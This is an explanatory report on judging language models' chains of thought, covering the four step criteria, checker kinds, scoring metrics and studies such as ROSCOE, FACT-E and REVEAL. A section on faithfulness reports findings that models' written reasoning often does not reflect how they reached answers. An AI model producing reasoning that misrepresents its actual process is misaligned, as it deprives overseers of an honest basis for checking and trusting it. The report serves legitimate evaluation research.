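# How the quality of a language model's chain of thought is judged: logic, facts, critic models and human experts

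## What a chain of thought is and how a step can be wrong

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Researchers also call it a trace. For instance, a model asked how much syrup to give a sick child may work out the dose in milligrams, then the strength of the syrup, and then state a volume. People and other programs can check this text for mistakes.

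The technique dates from 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began as a way of prompting models, which answered simple logic and math problems better when the prompt included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write out these steps without being prompted to.

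*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the extra text helps. A model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, making a single pass through its layers for each token. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass cannot run longer for a harder problem. But the model can write down partial results and use them in later passes, continuing for as many tokens as the problem needs. The paper cites an idealised mathematical analysis in which a model allowed to write *t* tokens can simulate any *t*-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

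### Why a right answer is weak evidence

Outcome evaluation judges only the final answer, usually by comparing it with an answer key, while process evaluation judges the steps that led to it. Outcome evaluation takes much less work, and Nwadike and colleagues observe that developers mostly report progress in reasoning as the share of answers a model gets right.

A model can get an answer right without reasoning well, for example by recalling it. Nwadike and colleagues give an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the definition can pick "appeal to ignorance" without reasoning. Familiarity with a type of question can also reduce the need for reasoning, even when the exact question is new. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason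 through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may need to do little more than complete a pattern.

A model can also write bad steps and guess the answer straight from the question. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), calls this shortcut reasoning. It is not rare. In ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, the share of right answers that came with faulty steps reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Faulty steps may not matter to someone who wants only the answer, but they matter a good deal to a student who learns the method from the trace or a programmer who uses an intermediate result elsewhere.

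### Cutting a trace into steps

Lee and Hockenmaier divide the material into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives, including the question and any documents that a search system has retrieved. A step is one unit of the trace that a checker judges separately.

Researchers usually split a chain of thought into steps at the end of each sentence or at blank lines. Models format their reasoning differently depending on their training texts, so the same rule produces steps of very different sizes. Some researchers instead split by grammatical structure or ask a language model to do it. The choice affects the results, because one wrong multiplication makes a fifth of the steps wrong in a chain of five steps, but all of it wrong when the chain is a single paragraph counted as one step.

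### The four criteria

Papers in this field use words such as "factuality", "hallucination" and "informativeness" in overlapping senses. Lee and Hockenmaier sort them into four criteria.

**Groundedness** means that a step agrees with the question and the evidence supplied with it. If a retrieved document gives a musician's birthplace as New York and the step gives it as Chicago, the step is ungrounded.

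**Validity** means that a step follows from what came before it and contains no mistake of logic or calculation. Some researchers require that the earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that the new step does not contradict them. In mathematics the test is usually whether the calculation is correct.

The same sentence can be ungrounded in one context and invalid in another. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, a step gives 1965 as the year Albert Einstein died. The step is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955. If the trace has instead established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because those premises lead to 1955.

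**Coherence** means that everything a step relies on has already appeared. A step that begins "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier explains the 42. The step may still be valid, since a reader might be able to derive the 42 from the query. Coherence is the most subjective criterion, because every writer leaves out what seems obvious. Two groups of annotators using the same collection of science explanations disagreed over whether the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" was a necessary step.

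A step has **utility** if it brings the solution closer to the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate this with a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, here 5, 7, 6 and 4. The step 5 + 7 = 12 has utility because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 complete the solution. The step 5 × 7 = 35 is also correct arithmetic, but it lacks utility because 35, 6 and 4 cannot be combined to make 24.

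A step's utility can also be estimated statistically. Researchers have a model finish the solution many times from that step, and the step's value is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If eight attempts in ten succeed, the value is 0.8. The method is easy to apply on a large scale because it needs only the correct answer and no human marking. However, it can give a wrong step a high value if the model usually recovers from the error.

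### One dose of syrup

An invented example shows how the familiar faults of argument fit these criteria. A child weighs 20 kg. The dose of a (fictitious) medicine is 15 mg per kg of body weight, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. What volume should the child get? A sound trace might run like this:

1. The child weighs 20 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kg.
2. The dose is therefore 20 × 15 = 300 mg.
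3. The syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml.
4. So 1 ml of syrup contains 120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg.
5. 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5, so the child should get 12.5 ml.

Each row of the table puts one fault into that trace and leaves the rest alone, apart from carrying any changed number forward.

| Everyday fault | Change to the trace | Criterion it fails | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Step 3: "The syrup contains 125 mg in every 5 ml." | Groundedness | 12 ml |
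| Unsupported assertion | Step 3: "The syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml, as every brand does." | Groundedness | 12.5 ml |
| Invalid inference | Step 4: "So 1 ml of syrup contains 120 ÷ 5 = 20 mg." | Validity | 15 ml |
| Non-sequitur | Step 2: "The dose is therefore 20 × 15 = 300 mg, so one dose lasts all day." | Validity | 12.5 ml |
| Missing premise | Step 4 disappears, and 24 turns up in step 5 without explanation. | Coherence | 12.5 ml |
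| Irrelevance | A new step after step 1: "20 kg is the same as 20,000 g." | Utility | 12.5 ml |

Outcome evaluation catches two of the six, the false statement and the invalid inference. It passes the other four, though not all of them are harmless. For example, a parent who believes every brand has the same strength may measure out 12.5 ml from a stronger bottle and give too much.

Whether the non-sequitur counts as valid depends on how validity is defined. The question and the earlier steps neither imply nor contradict the claim that one dose lasts all day, so a checker that requires entailment should reject the step, while one that looks only for contradictions will let it through.

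Markers can disagree about how many errors follow from the false statement. Once step 3 gives 125 mg, steps 4 and 5 correctly derive 25 mg per ml and 12 ml. Both steps are valid because they follow from what came before, but their numbers are wrong for this child. One marker will report only the error in step 3, while another will also count steps 4 and 5 and report three.

Reasoning models often correct themselves, which makes their steps harder to judge. Suppose the trace reads "1 ml contains 20 mg. Wait, 120 ÷ 5 is 24." The first sentence is wrong, the second corrects it, and the final answer is right. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing metrics were not designed for such traces and will give them lower scores, although a human reader might well count the correction in the model's favour.

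Each of the original five steps agrees with the question, follows from the ones before it, relies on nothing unstated and moves towards the answer. But if the question came from a parent who means to give the syrup tonight, a clinician could object that nobody asked what other medicines the child takes. A cold remedy the child has already had may contain the same ingredient, and the 300 mg would then add to that dose. The trace lacks professional soundness, meaning that a competent practitioner would not accept it as a basis for action. A checker that goes through the steps one at a time would find nothing to flag, so the clinicians' objections to real medical reasoning that the FindTheFlaws project collected deserve attention.

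### The kinds of checker

An **entailment model** takes two sentences and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A **process reward model** (PRM), trained on many labelled steps, gives each step a numerical score. A **critic model** checks another model's reasoning for errors and identifies where they occur. A **judge model** returns a score or verdict based on written criteria. A **human expert** reads the trace as they would a colleague's work and can object to what it leaves out.

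These kinds of checker overlap, and Lee and Hockenmaier treat critic and judge models as one kind. Checkers of the same kind can also measure different criteria. PRMs are the clearest example, since some learn from labels for validity and others from the statistical version of utility. When Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for PRMs built on the same base model, those trained on utility were significantly worse at recognising invalid steps. Models that judged validity well also tended to judge coherence well.

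### Measuring a checker

A checker can fail by rejecting sound solutions or by accepting flawed ones. A single percentage can easily hide which kind of error occurred, so it is better to report two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound solutions that the checker accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed solutions that it rejects.

Suppose that a checker accepts 95 of 100 sound solutions and rejects 40 of 100 flawed ones. It is right 135 times out of 200, or 67.5%, which sounds tolerable until one notices that it lets through 60 of the 100 flawed solutions. Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, brings the weakness out:

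balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR) = 2 × 0.95 × 0.40 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.56

People usually multiply the result by 100 and report it as 56. A checker with more even rates, a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 65%, is also right 67.5% of the time on the same 200 solutions, but its balanced F1 is about 67. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers, so a checker cannot make up for a poor TNR by accepting nearly everything.

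Plain accuracy also depends on how many of the solutions are sound. The next table compares the 95/40 checker with one that accepts every solution, on three sets of 1,000 solutions.

| Sound solutions in 1,000 | Accuracy of the 95/40 checker | Accuracy of accepting everything | Flawed share of what the 95/40 checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 89.5% | 90% | 7% |
| 500 | 67.5% | 50% | 39% |
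| 200 | 51% | 20% | 72% |

When nine solutions in ten are sound, a checker that accepts everything scores half a point higher than the real one, but its TNR and balanced F1 are both zero. The last column matters most to a person relying on the checker. On easy problems, the checker's approval is useful evidence that a solution is sound, but on problems that the model mostly gets wrong, nearly three quarters of the solutions it approves are flawed.

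Balanced F1 treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but when checking a drug dose, one is worse than the other. If the score is computed over whole solutions, a checker also gets full credit for rejecting a flawed solution even when the step it objected to was correct.

### Good reasoning and faithful reasoning

This report is about the quality of the written reasoning, which is separate from whether that reasoning reports what the model actually computed on the way to its answer, a property usually called faithfulness. A student who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes out a flawless derivation has produced good reasoning that is unfaithful. Reasoning can also be faithful but poor, as when a student honestly writes down a muddled method.

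Papers use the word "faithful" in different senses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that many papers call a text faithful when it is consistent with the query and the earlier steps, which amounts to groundedness and validity. Nwadike and colleagues use the word only for a trace that reflects the information the model relied on. Their simple test is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes with it. In the syrup example, an experimenter could replace 24 mg in step 4 with 30 mg and let the model continue. An answer of 10 ml would suggest that the model was using the step, while 12.5 ml would suggest that it was not, unless it had corrected the altered number without saying so.

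Several findings give good reason to doubt that traces are faithful. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the traces of leading open models had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raises the same concern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the rationales models write are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trust".

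Nwadike and colleagues think it would be a mistake to give up on traces because of this. They cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many tests are too strict, because a trace can help produce an answer without mentioning everything that influenced it. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine also accepted that negative findings, particularly those on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

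We can check the steps in a chain of thought without settling whether they show how the model reached its answer. A proof is correct or incorrect however the model came to write it, and a pharmacist can check a dose calculation without knowing what the model computed internally. But if the good steps had no part in producing the answer, they are little help in predicting how the model will do on the next child's dose.

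### How much of the trace outsiders can see

People outside the leading American AI companies mostly cannot read their models' raw chains of thought. Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly revealed raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had adopted the same policy. The companies' developer documentation confirms this.

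Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they have to request it because the field is empty by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers summaries on request. Google provides only summaries for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, according to its *Gemini thinking*.

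Access to the full chain of thought used to be wider in some cases. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's documentation for Claude on its AWS cloud, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models had to contact their account team. Some developers still show the full chain of thought. *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how its V4 models return the chain of thought alongside the answer, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software that runs the gpt-oss models should pass on the raw text.

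A summary of a chain of thought is a poor basis for judging its steps. If step 4 of the syrup calculation is missing from a summary, the model may have skipped it or the summariser may have cut it, and the reader cannot tell which. The summariser could also make a mistaken step look right. The document that OpenAI released in May 2026 with its proof on the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, has much the same limitations. Quanta Magazine describes it as a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought and says that two human experts produced it with the help of another OpenAI model.

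Outsiders who need the steps as the model generated them therefore have to study models such as DeepSeek's or gpt-oss. They can still use the same four criteria to judge the solution in a closed model's answer, whether that is a proof, a diagnosis or a legal argument.

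## Scoring a whole trace for coherence and logic: from ROSCOE to judge models

A program can score a trace by comparing it with a human-written solution, but such solutions are expensive, and a sound trace may take a different route. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva et al., 2022) offered an early alternative, a suite of scores computed from only the question and the trace.

The scores fall into four families. Semantic alignment scores measure how closely the steps match the sentences of the question by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Semantic similarity scores compare larger pieces of text and detect repeated steps. Logical inference scores detect contradictions, and language coherence scores cover grammar and how predictable the wording is.

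### The strongest contradiction

One of the logical inference scores, self-consistency, relies on an entailment model. The model takes every pair of steps and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. Only the highest probability counts:

self-consistency = 1 − max p(step *i* contradicts step *j*), over all pairs of steps

Suppose a trace about the child's syrup begins "The dose is 300 mg" and continues "The syrup contains 24 mg in every ml". The table shows three possible third steps, with invented probabilities. The probability of a contradiction for the first two steps is 0.02 in all three cases.

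| Third step | Contradicts step 1 | Contradicts step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The child should get 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5 ml." | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| "At 20 mg per ml, the child should get 15 ml." | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| "One dose therefore lasts all day." | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The second trace rightly gets a poor score because its last step changes the strength of the syrup. The third trace gets the best score because its unsupported step contradicts neither the dose nor the strength.

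Using the maximum also makes the score unreliable for long traces. Three steps make three pairs, but 100 steps make 4,950. If the entailment model wrongly classifies one pair in a thousand as a contradiction, a sound trace of 100 steps will have about five false positives, and one is enough to ruin the score. Self-corrections also lower the score, since they do contradict an earlier step.

*ReCEval* (Prasad and colleagues, 2023) checks whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, not just whether it avoids contradicting them. It also checks whether the step adds information that helps to reach the answer. Checking that each step follows is the right way to catch a leap in reasoning, but the result still depends on how well an entailment model can recognise a valid inference.

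### A rubric for a judge model

Much of the newer work uses a judge model, which can read the whole trace and apply instructions written in ordinary language. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The judge received the question, the full response, the correct answer and a rubric, and gave a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on each of four dimensions. Scoring 13,500 traces cost about $12.

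The dimensions come from Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria, but the names and boundaries have shifted. "Faithfulness" here means internal consistency.

| Dimension | Nearest criterion | Reasons to deduct points |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Validity | Contradictions, unjustified leaps, hidden assumptions, going off topic |
| Coherence | Coherence | Abrupt transitions, missing links, dangling references, steps out of order |
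| Utility | Utility, plus correct calculation | Wrong calculations, repetition, circular logic, steps that lead nowhere |
| Factuality | Groundedness | Invented facts, misreadings of the question, unsupported assumptions |

Pathak and colleagues score a trace by subtracting 1 from each mark, dividing by 4 and averaging the results, which they report out of 100. One of their examples comes from Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model. Asked how many pages a day someone reads if a 249-page book takes three days, the model correctly divided and got 83. It then repeated phrases about producing its final answer for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave it 5 for factuality, 2 for faithfulness and 1 each for utility and coherence. The trace therefore scored 31 out of 100, although it would get full marks if only the answer were checked.

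### Why only the most confident traces count

A model can produce many traces for the same question. Deployed systems often pick one output, and many pick the one with the highest model confidence, so averaging over all traces gives weight to some that a user would rarely see. Pathak and colleagues also argue that a right answer in a low-confidence trace is more likely to be a coincidence.

They therefore sampled 16 traces per question and ranked them by confidence, measured as the average probability the model assigned to the least likely tenth of the tokens in a trace. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average reasoning score of the most confident 10% of a model's traces on a benchmark, estimated from a sample of 50.

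The experiment tested nine small open models (up to 14 billion parameters) on six benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math both got 63.6% of the answers right on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the DeepSeek model's filtered score was 94.0 and Qwen2.5-Math's was 77.5. Qwen2.5-7B had the best average accuracy but ranked seventh on reasoning, while the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model ranked eighth on accuracy and second on reasoning.

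Phi-4-Reasoning's average reasoning score was 81.5 over the more confident half of its traces but only 69.7 over the most confident 10%. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so traces that looped had higher confidence even though the text was worse. On the mathematical benchmarks, a process reward model that scored all the traces ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first of the nine models, because each repeated step was valid by itself. The filtered score ranked it eighth. Judging the whole trace can therefore catch repetition that a checker misses when it looks at one step at a time.

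The filtered score also partly predicted how much a model's score would change if its most confident trace was picked instead of a random one for the same question. Pathak and colleagues found that picking the confident trace lowered Phi-4-Reasoning's score by 13 points on average and raised that of the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model by 8. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the filtered score had a correlation of 0.49 with these changes, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.37 when a different company's model graded the changes. Accuracy had no significant correlation with these changes.

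All of this depends on the judge's marks. Ten people marked 500 traces without seeing the judge's scores, and 78% of the judge's marks were within one point of theirs. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two markers choosing at random from 1 to 5 would be within a point of each other 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is more convincing. But only one person marked each trace, so we don't know how closely people would have agreed with each other. The judge and the people also both saw the correct answer, which could have made their marks more similar.

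The four dimensions may amount to only two. Average scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, and only factuality behaved differently. Perhaps bad reasoning usually fails on all three at once, or GPT-4o-mini's three scores may all reflect a single overall judgment of the reasoning.

### Damaging the trace to test the judge

The main objection to judge models is that they may approve a fluent text whose steps do not follow from one another. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) identify two likely causes in *FACT-E*. Models tend to rate their own output favourably, and they can mistake familiar wording or shared vocabulary for a logical connection.

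In one of their examples, the question asks for the value of 1 raised to an enormous power. A trace mentions that any number to the power of 0 is 1, which is irrelevant, and then gives the right answer for the right reason. A judge that simply rated the traces gave this one about the same high score as a cleaner solution.

FACT-E replaces the request for a rating with a series of comparisons:

1. Cut the trace in two after one of its steps, and keep the first part.
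2. Have a model write a new second part that contains a specified error.
3. Show the judge the original and the damaged continuation, and ask which follows better from the first part.
4. Repeat this at other cuts and with other errors, and record how often the original wins.

The errors are of five types: a wrong operation, a swapped concept, a false generalisation, steps in the wrong order, and a contradiction of something already established. Both continuations come from a language model and share the same opening, so any bias the judge has towards that style should affect them about equally. Damaging the original steps should make the text clearly worse if they follow logically, but if they don't, the judge has less reason to prefer them.

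FACT-E multiplies two numbers to get the final score. The first is the share of comparisons that the original trace wins. For the second, the judge decides several times whether the trace leads to the correct answer, and FACT-E averages the probabilities of the positive verdicts, counting each negative one as zero. For example, a four-step trace has three places to cut, which makes 15 comparisons if all five errors are used. If the original wins 12 of them and the second number is 0.95, the score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The trace with the stray remark about powers of 0 scored 0.596.

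Sun and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, FACT-E chose among several traces for the same question, and they counted how often the chosen trace had the right answer. The full version ranked first or second in 8 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics, its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary chain of thought and 83.3% for the best rival method. With Qwen3 on the same problems, it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought.

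The second test used the chosen traces as worked examples in a prompt. The largest gain was for GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions, from 49.6% to 63.4%. In the third test, the prompt included flawed examples, and filtering them out with FACT-E gave the best accuracy in most settings.

All of these tests measure final answers, and none compares FACT-E's verdicts with steps that people have marked as sound or flawed. They show that the method helps to find useful traces, but not that it can identify whether a step follows logically. Another problem is that the published prompt for the second half of the score includes the correct answer. If the experiment on choosing traces used that prompt, the judge could have preferred traces with the right answer without examining their reasoning.

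In these comparisons, a trace with a subtle mistake can still beat a continuation with an obvious one. Fluency also still counts, because the prompt is to choose the more "logical, coherent, and fluent" option.

### How often the scores agree with people

In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) compared their metric, MarODE, with human judgments. MarODE rewards traces in which neighbouring steps resemble each other more than distant ones do, penalises repetition and changes of direction, and uses an entailment model to compare the steps with the evidence.

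They measured agreement with Somers' *D*. Take every pair of traces to which the human markers gave different marks, and see whether the metric puts the two in the same order:

*D* = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all such pairs, including those the metric scores equally

*D* is 1 for a metric that always agrees with the markers' order, −1 for one that always reverses it, and about 0 for one that guesses at random. A metric that puts 60 pairs out of 100 in the right order and 40 in the wrong order has a *D* of 0.2.

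Three experts assessed 600 traces, 150 from each of four benchmarks. The table gives the agreement of each method with their judgments.

| Benchmark | MarODE | ROSCOE average | ReCEval | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science) | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| ProofWriter (formal logic) | 0.34 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
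| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

MarODE did best on three of the four, but all the scores are low. Even its 0.34 on formal logic means that, if there were no ties, it put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

The judge model's zeros are hard to reconcile with the rank correlation of 0.73 that Pathak and colleagues found. The two studies used different judges and measures, but the difference in traces probably matters more, because it is much easier to tell a bad trace from a decent one than to rank two decent ones. Pathak and colleagues drew their traces from nine models of very uneven ability, so some were plainly bad, while Nandi and colleagues used orderly traces with clearly stated conclusions.

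Nandi and colleagues also applied up to six of 14 kinds of damage to traces about political claims, and checked whether the scores fell as the damage increased. MarODE's *D* was between 0.24 and 0.29, depending on the model that wrote the traces, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the ROSCOE average and less than 0.05 for the judge. Nandi and colleagues report that ROSCOE had reached perfect correlations on many datasets when its designers chose the damage. MarODE's designers also chose the damage in this test, so the expert judgments are better evidence for it.

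### What a correlation with accuracy leaves open

Expert judgments are expensive, and many researchers use benchmark accuracy as a substitute. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which evidence supports a claim by way of a warrant, the principle that connects the two. They add labels from psychology for moments when a thinker monitors or evaluates their own progress. A small classifier labels every sentence, and fixed rules turn the labels into a score:

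TRACE = 0.7 × quality of the individual sentences + 0.3 × quality of the transitions

A move from evidence to a claim counts as a good transition, and a move from self-monitoring to a hedge counts as a bad one. With 6 good, 2 bad and 2 neutral transitions, the second part of the score is ½ × ((6 − 2) ÷ 10 + 1) = 0.7. The calculation does not account for whether the evidence is true or supports the claim.

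Kim and Yang applied TRACE to about 26,000 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, far stronger than the correlation for trace length or variety of vocabulary. But each of the 273 data points is an average for one model on one benchmark. Harder questions tend to produce both more mistakes and messier, more hesitant prose, so a score that only picked up hesitation could follow accuracy quite well without detecting any bad inferences. Kim and Yang also calculated the correlation separately for each model, but this does not remove the problem, because the benchmarks still differ in difficulty.

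When models answer the same questions, TRACE scores can be a poor guide to accuracy. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 got 92% of the answers right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, yet their average scores were 0.581 and 0.582. Traces with right answers scored higher on average than those with wrong ones, but only by 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Accuracy is also the wrong target for a measure of soundness, because right answers can come with faulty steps, as they often did in ProcessBench. A good measure should penalize those traces despite their correct answers, so it should not correlate perfectly with accuracy. Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE gives high scores to fluent reasoning from a false premise and low scores to hesitant reasoning, even when it reaches the right answer.

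Using TRACE as a training reward also raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics to 84.7%, compared with 77.9% when the reward covered only right answers and length. This makes TRACE useful to developers, but it is another result about the accuracy of answers rather than the quality of the reasoning.

### Whether people would do better

Human markers have biases too. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation or a slippery slope. Each participant saw either one of four authorship labels or no label, but people had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance. Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same comments under the same conditions.

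The labels made a large difference to people's ratings of the fallacies, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Participants rated the sound comments about the same whatever the label, so a human byline mainly raised the ratings of bad arguments. Participants were equally confident in their ratings under all four labels. The models' ratings of logic did not differ significantly between any two labels.

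This is a good argument for using judge models where a marker might be swayed by the supposed author. It is weaker evidence that they are better at logic, because their advantage was consistency, and people who saw no label distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones more sharply. People gave sound comments an average of 3.84, about 1.4 points more than they gave fallacious ones without a label. The gap was 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude.

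A person who marks a raw chain of thought usually knows that a machine wrote it, and the "AI" label did little harm in this experiment. The danger is greater when a professional has signed a model's reasoning. Still, the participants were members of the public reading short comments, and a specialist following a long argument in their own field may be harder to influence. People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition, so a person and a model checking the same argument might catch more errors together than either would alone.

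## Checking each step against evidence: REVEAL

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset mainly for testing automatic checkers. Human annotators labeled every step, with separate labels for facts and inferences, so readers can see which statement in a trace is false, which they couldn't learn from a score for the whole trace.

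The questions come from four existing collections. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need several facts, and MuSiQue has questions that link two facts. In Sports Understanding, the task is to judge whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and in Fermi it is to make a rough estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2 answered the questions. All three models predate reasoning models, and their traces were short, averaging 3.4 steps, with each sentence counted as a step.

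Thirteen annotators did the labelling, and nearly every judgment received five labels. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many disagreements about facts concerned how much general knowledge to add to a passage. Disagreements about inferences often involved calculations or units that were hard to verify.

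Jacovi and colleagues moved an answer to a separate set if it had a step where fewer than three annotators agreed on a label. This removed 18% of the answers and left 1,002, with 3,360 steps. The results below therefore describe the answers that people found easier to judge.

### The order of labelling

The annotators answered up to four questions about each step:

1. Is the step relevant to the question? An irrelevant step does not make the answer incorrect.
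2. Does it state a fact, draw an inference, or do both?
3. If it states a fact, do passages from Wikipedia fully support it, partly support it, contradict it, or leave it unsupported? Annotators read up to three passages and stopped at the first that fully supported or contradicted the step.
4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the question and the earlier steps?

For the fourth question, annotators assumed that every stated fact was true. Jacovi and colleagues separated checking a passage closely from following an argument because the two tasks can interfere with each other. Annotators gave no verdict on an inference that came after a faulty one.

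One example in the REVEAL paper is the question of whether California or Texas has the larger population. The labels in the table are based on the assumption that the passages give a population of about 29 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California.

| Step | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas population is 39.53m." | Fact | Contradicted |
| "California population is 39.24m." | Fact | Fully supported |
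| "Thus, Texas has a bigger population than California." | Inference | Correct |
| "So the answer is Texas." | Inference | Correct |

The answer is wrong, but only the first step is faulty. Another trace contains two true facts, that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, but its conclusion that a black widow would have use for peaches does not follow from them.

The models answered without the Wikipedia passages, which a search system retrieved afterwards. Groundedness in REVEAL therefore means that a step agrees with the retrieved passages, and a true step could fail the test if the search missed the evidence for it.

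### What "unsupported" can mean

Only 200 of the 1,002 answers were fully correct, meaning that every inference was correct and the passages fully supported every fact. Most of the others failed on facts. About 77% of all answers had at least one fact without full support, while 18.5% had a faulty inference. Among individual steps, 87.5% of the inferences were correct, but only 43.8% of the 1,979 factual steps had full support. Another 38.6% were unsupported, and the remaining 18% or so were partly supported or contradicted.

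An unsupported step may be false, true but missing from the passages, or impossible to look up. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and judged 19 to be false and 21 true. For 13 of the true steps, the search had found a relevant passage, but confirming the step took extra knowledge, such as what the initials ACM stand for. For six other true steps, the passages were irrelevant.

Some of the "false" verdicts are also doubtful. The paper's appendix describes 20 of the 40 steps and marks eight as false. It explains why four of these are wrong, including one that treats a football move called a "maradona" as part of basketball. For three others, such as the claim that the average American yard covers 8,000 square feet, it reports only that no evidence was found. The eighth gives the volume of the oceans as 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, which is about right, but the exponent was misread as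 12 in the analysis.

The number of errors among these 20 steps depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as an error | Errors in 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Any step that the passages do not support | 20 |
| Any step that further checking also fails to confirm | 7 |
| Only a step with a stated reason for being false | 4 |

Across the whole dataset, 56% of the factual steps are faulty if every unsupported step counts as an error. The figure falls to about 36% if 19 in 40 of the unsupported steps are false, as in the sample, and to 18% if none are. These estimates still count partly supported steps as faulty, and 40 steps is a small sample, but they suggest that the share of sound answers was higher than 20%.

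*FactBench* (2024), a benchmark for the factual accuracy of models' answers, uses "unsupported" differently. There it means that the evidence contradicts a statement, while "undecidable" means that there is too little evidence. Readers need to check these definitions before comparing error rates.

### Checking facts and checking logic

Jacovi and colleagues tested an entailment model and several critic models. The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the checker is right when it gives that label) and recall (what share of the steps that deserve the label get it). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels.

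| Checker | Facts: supported or not | Facts: supported, contradicted or neither | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (T5) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

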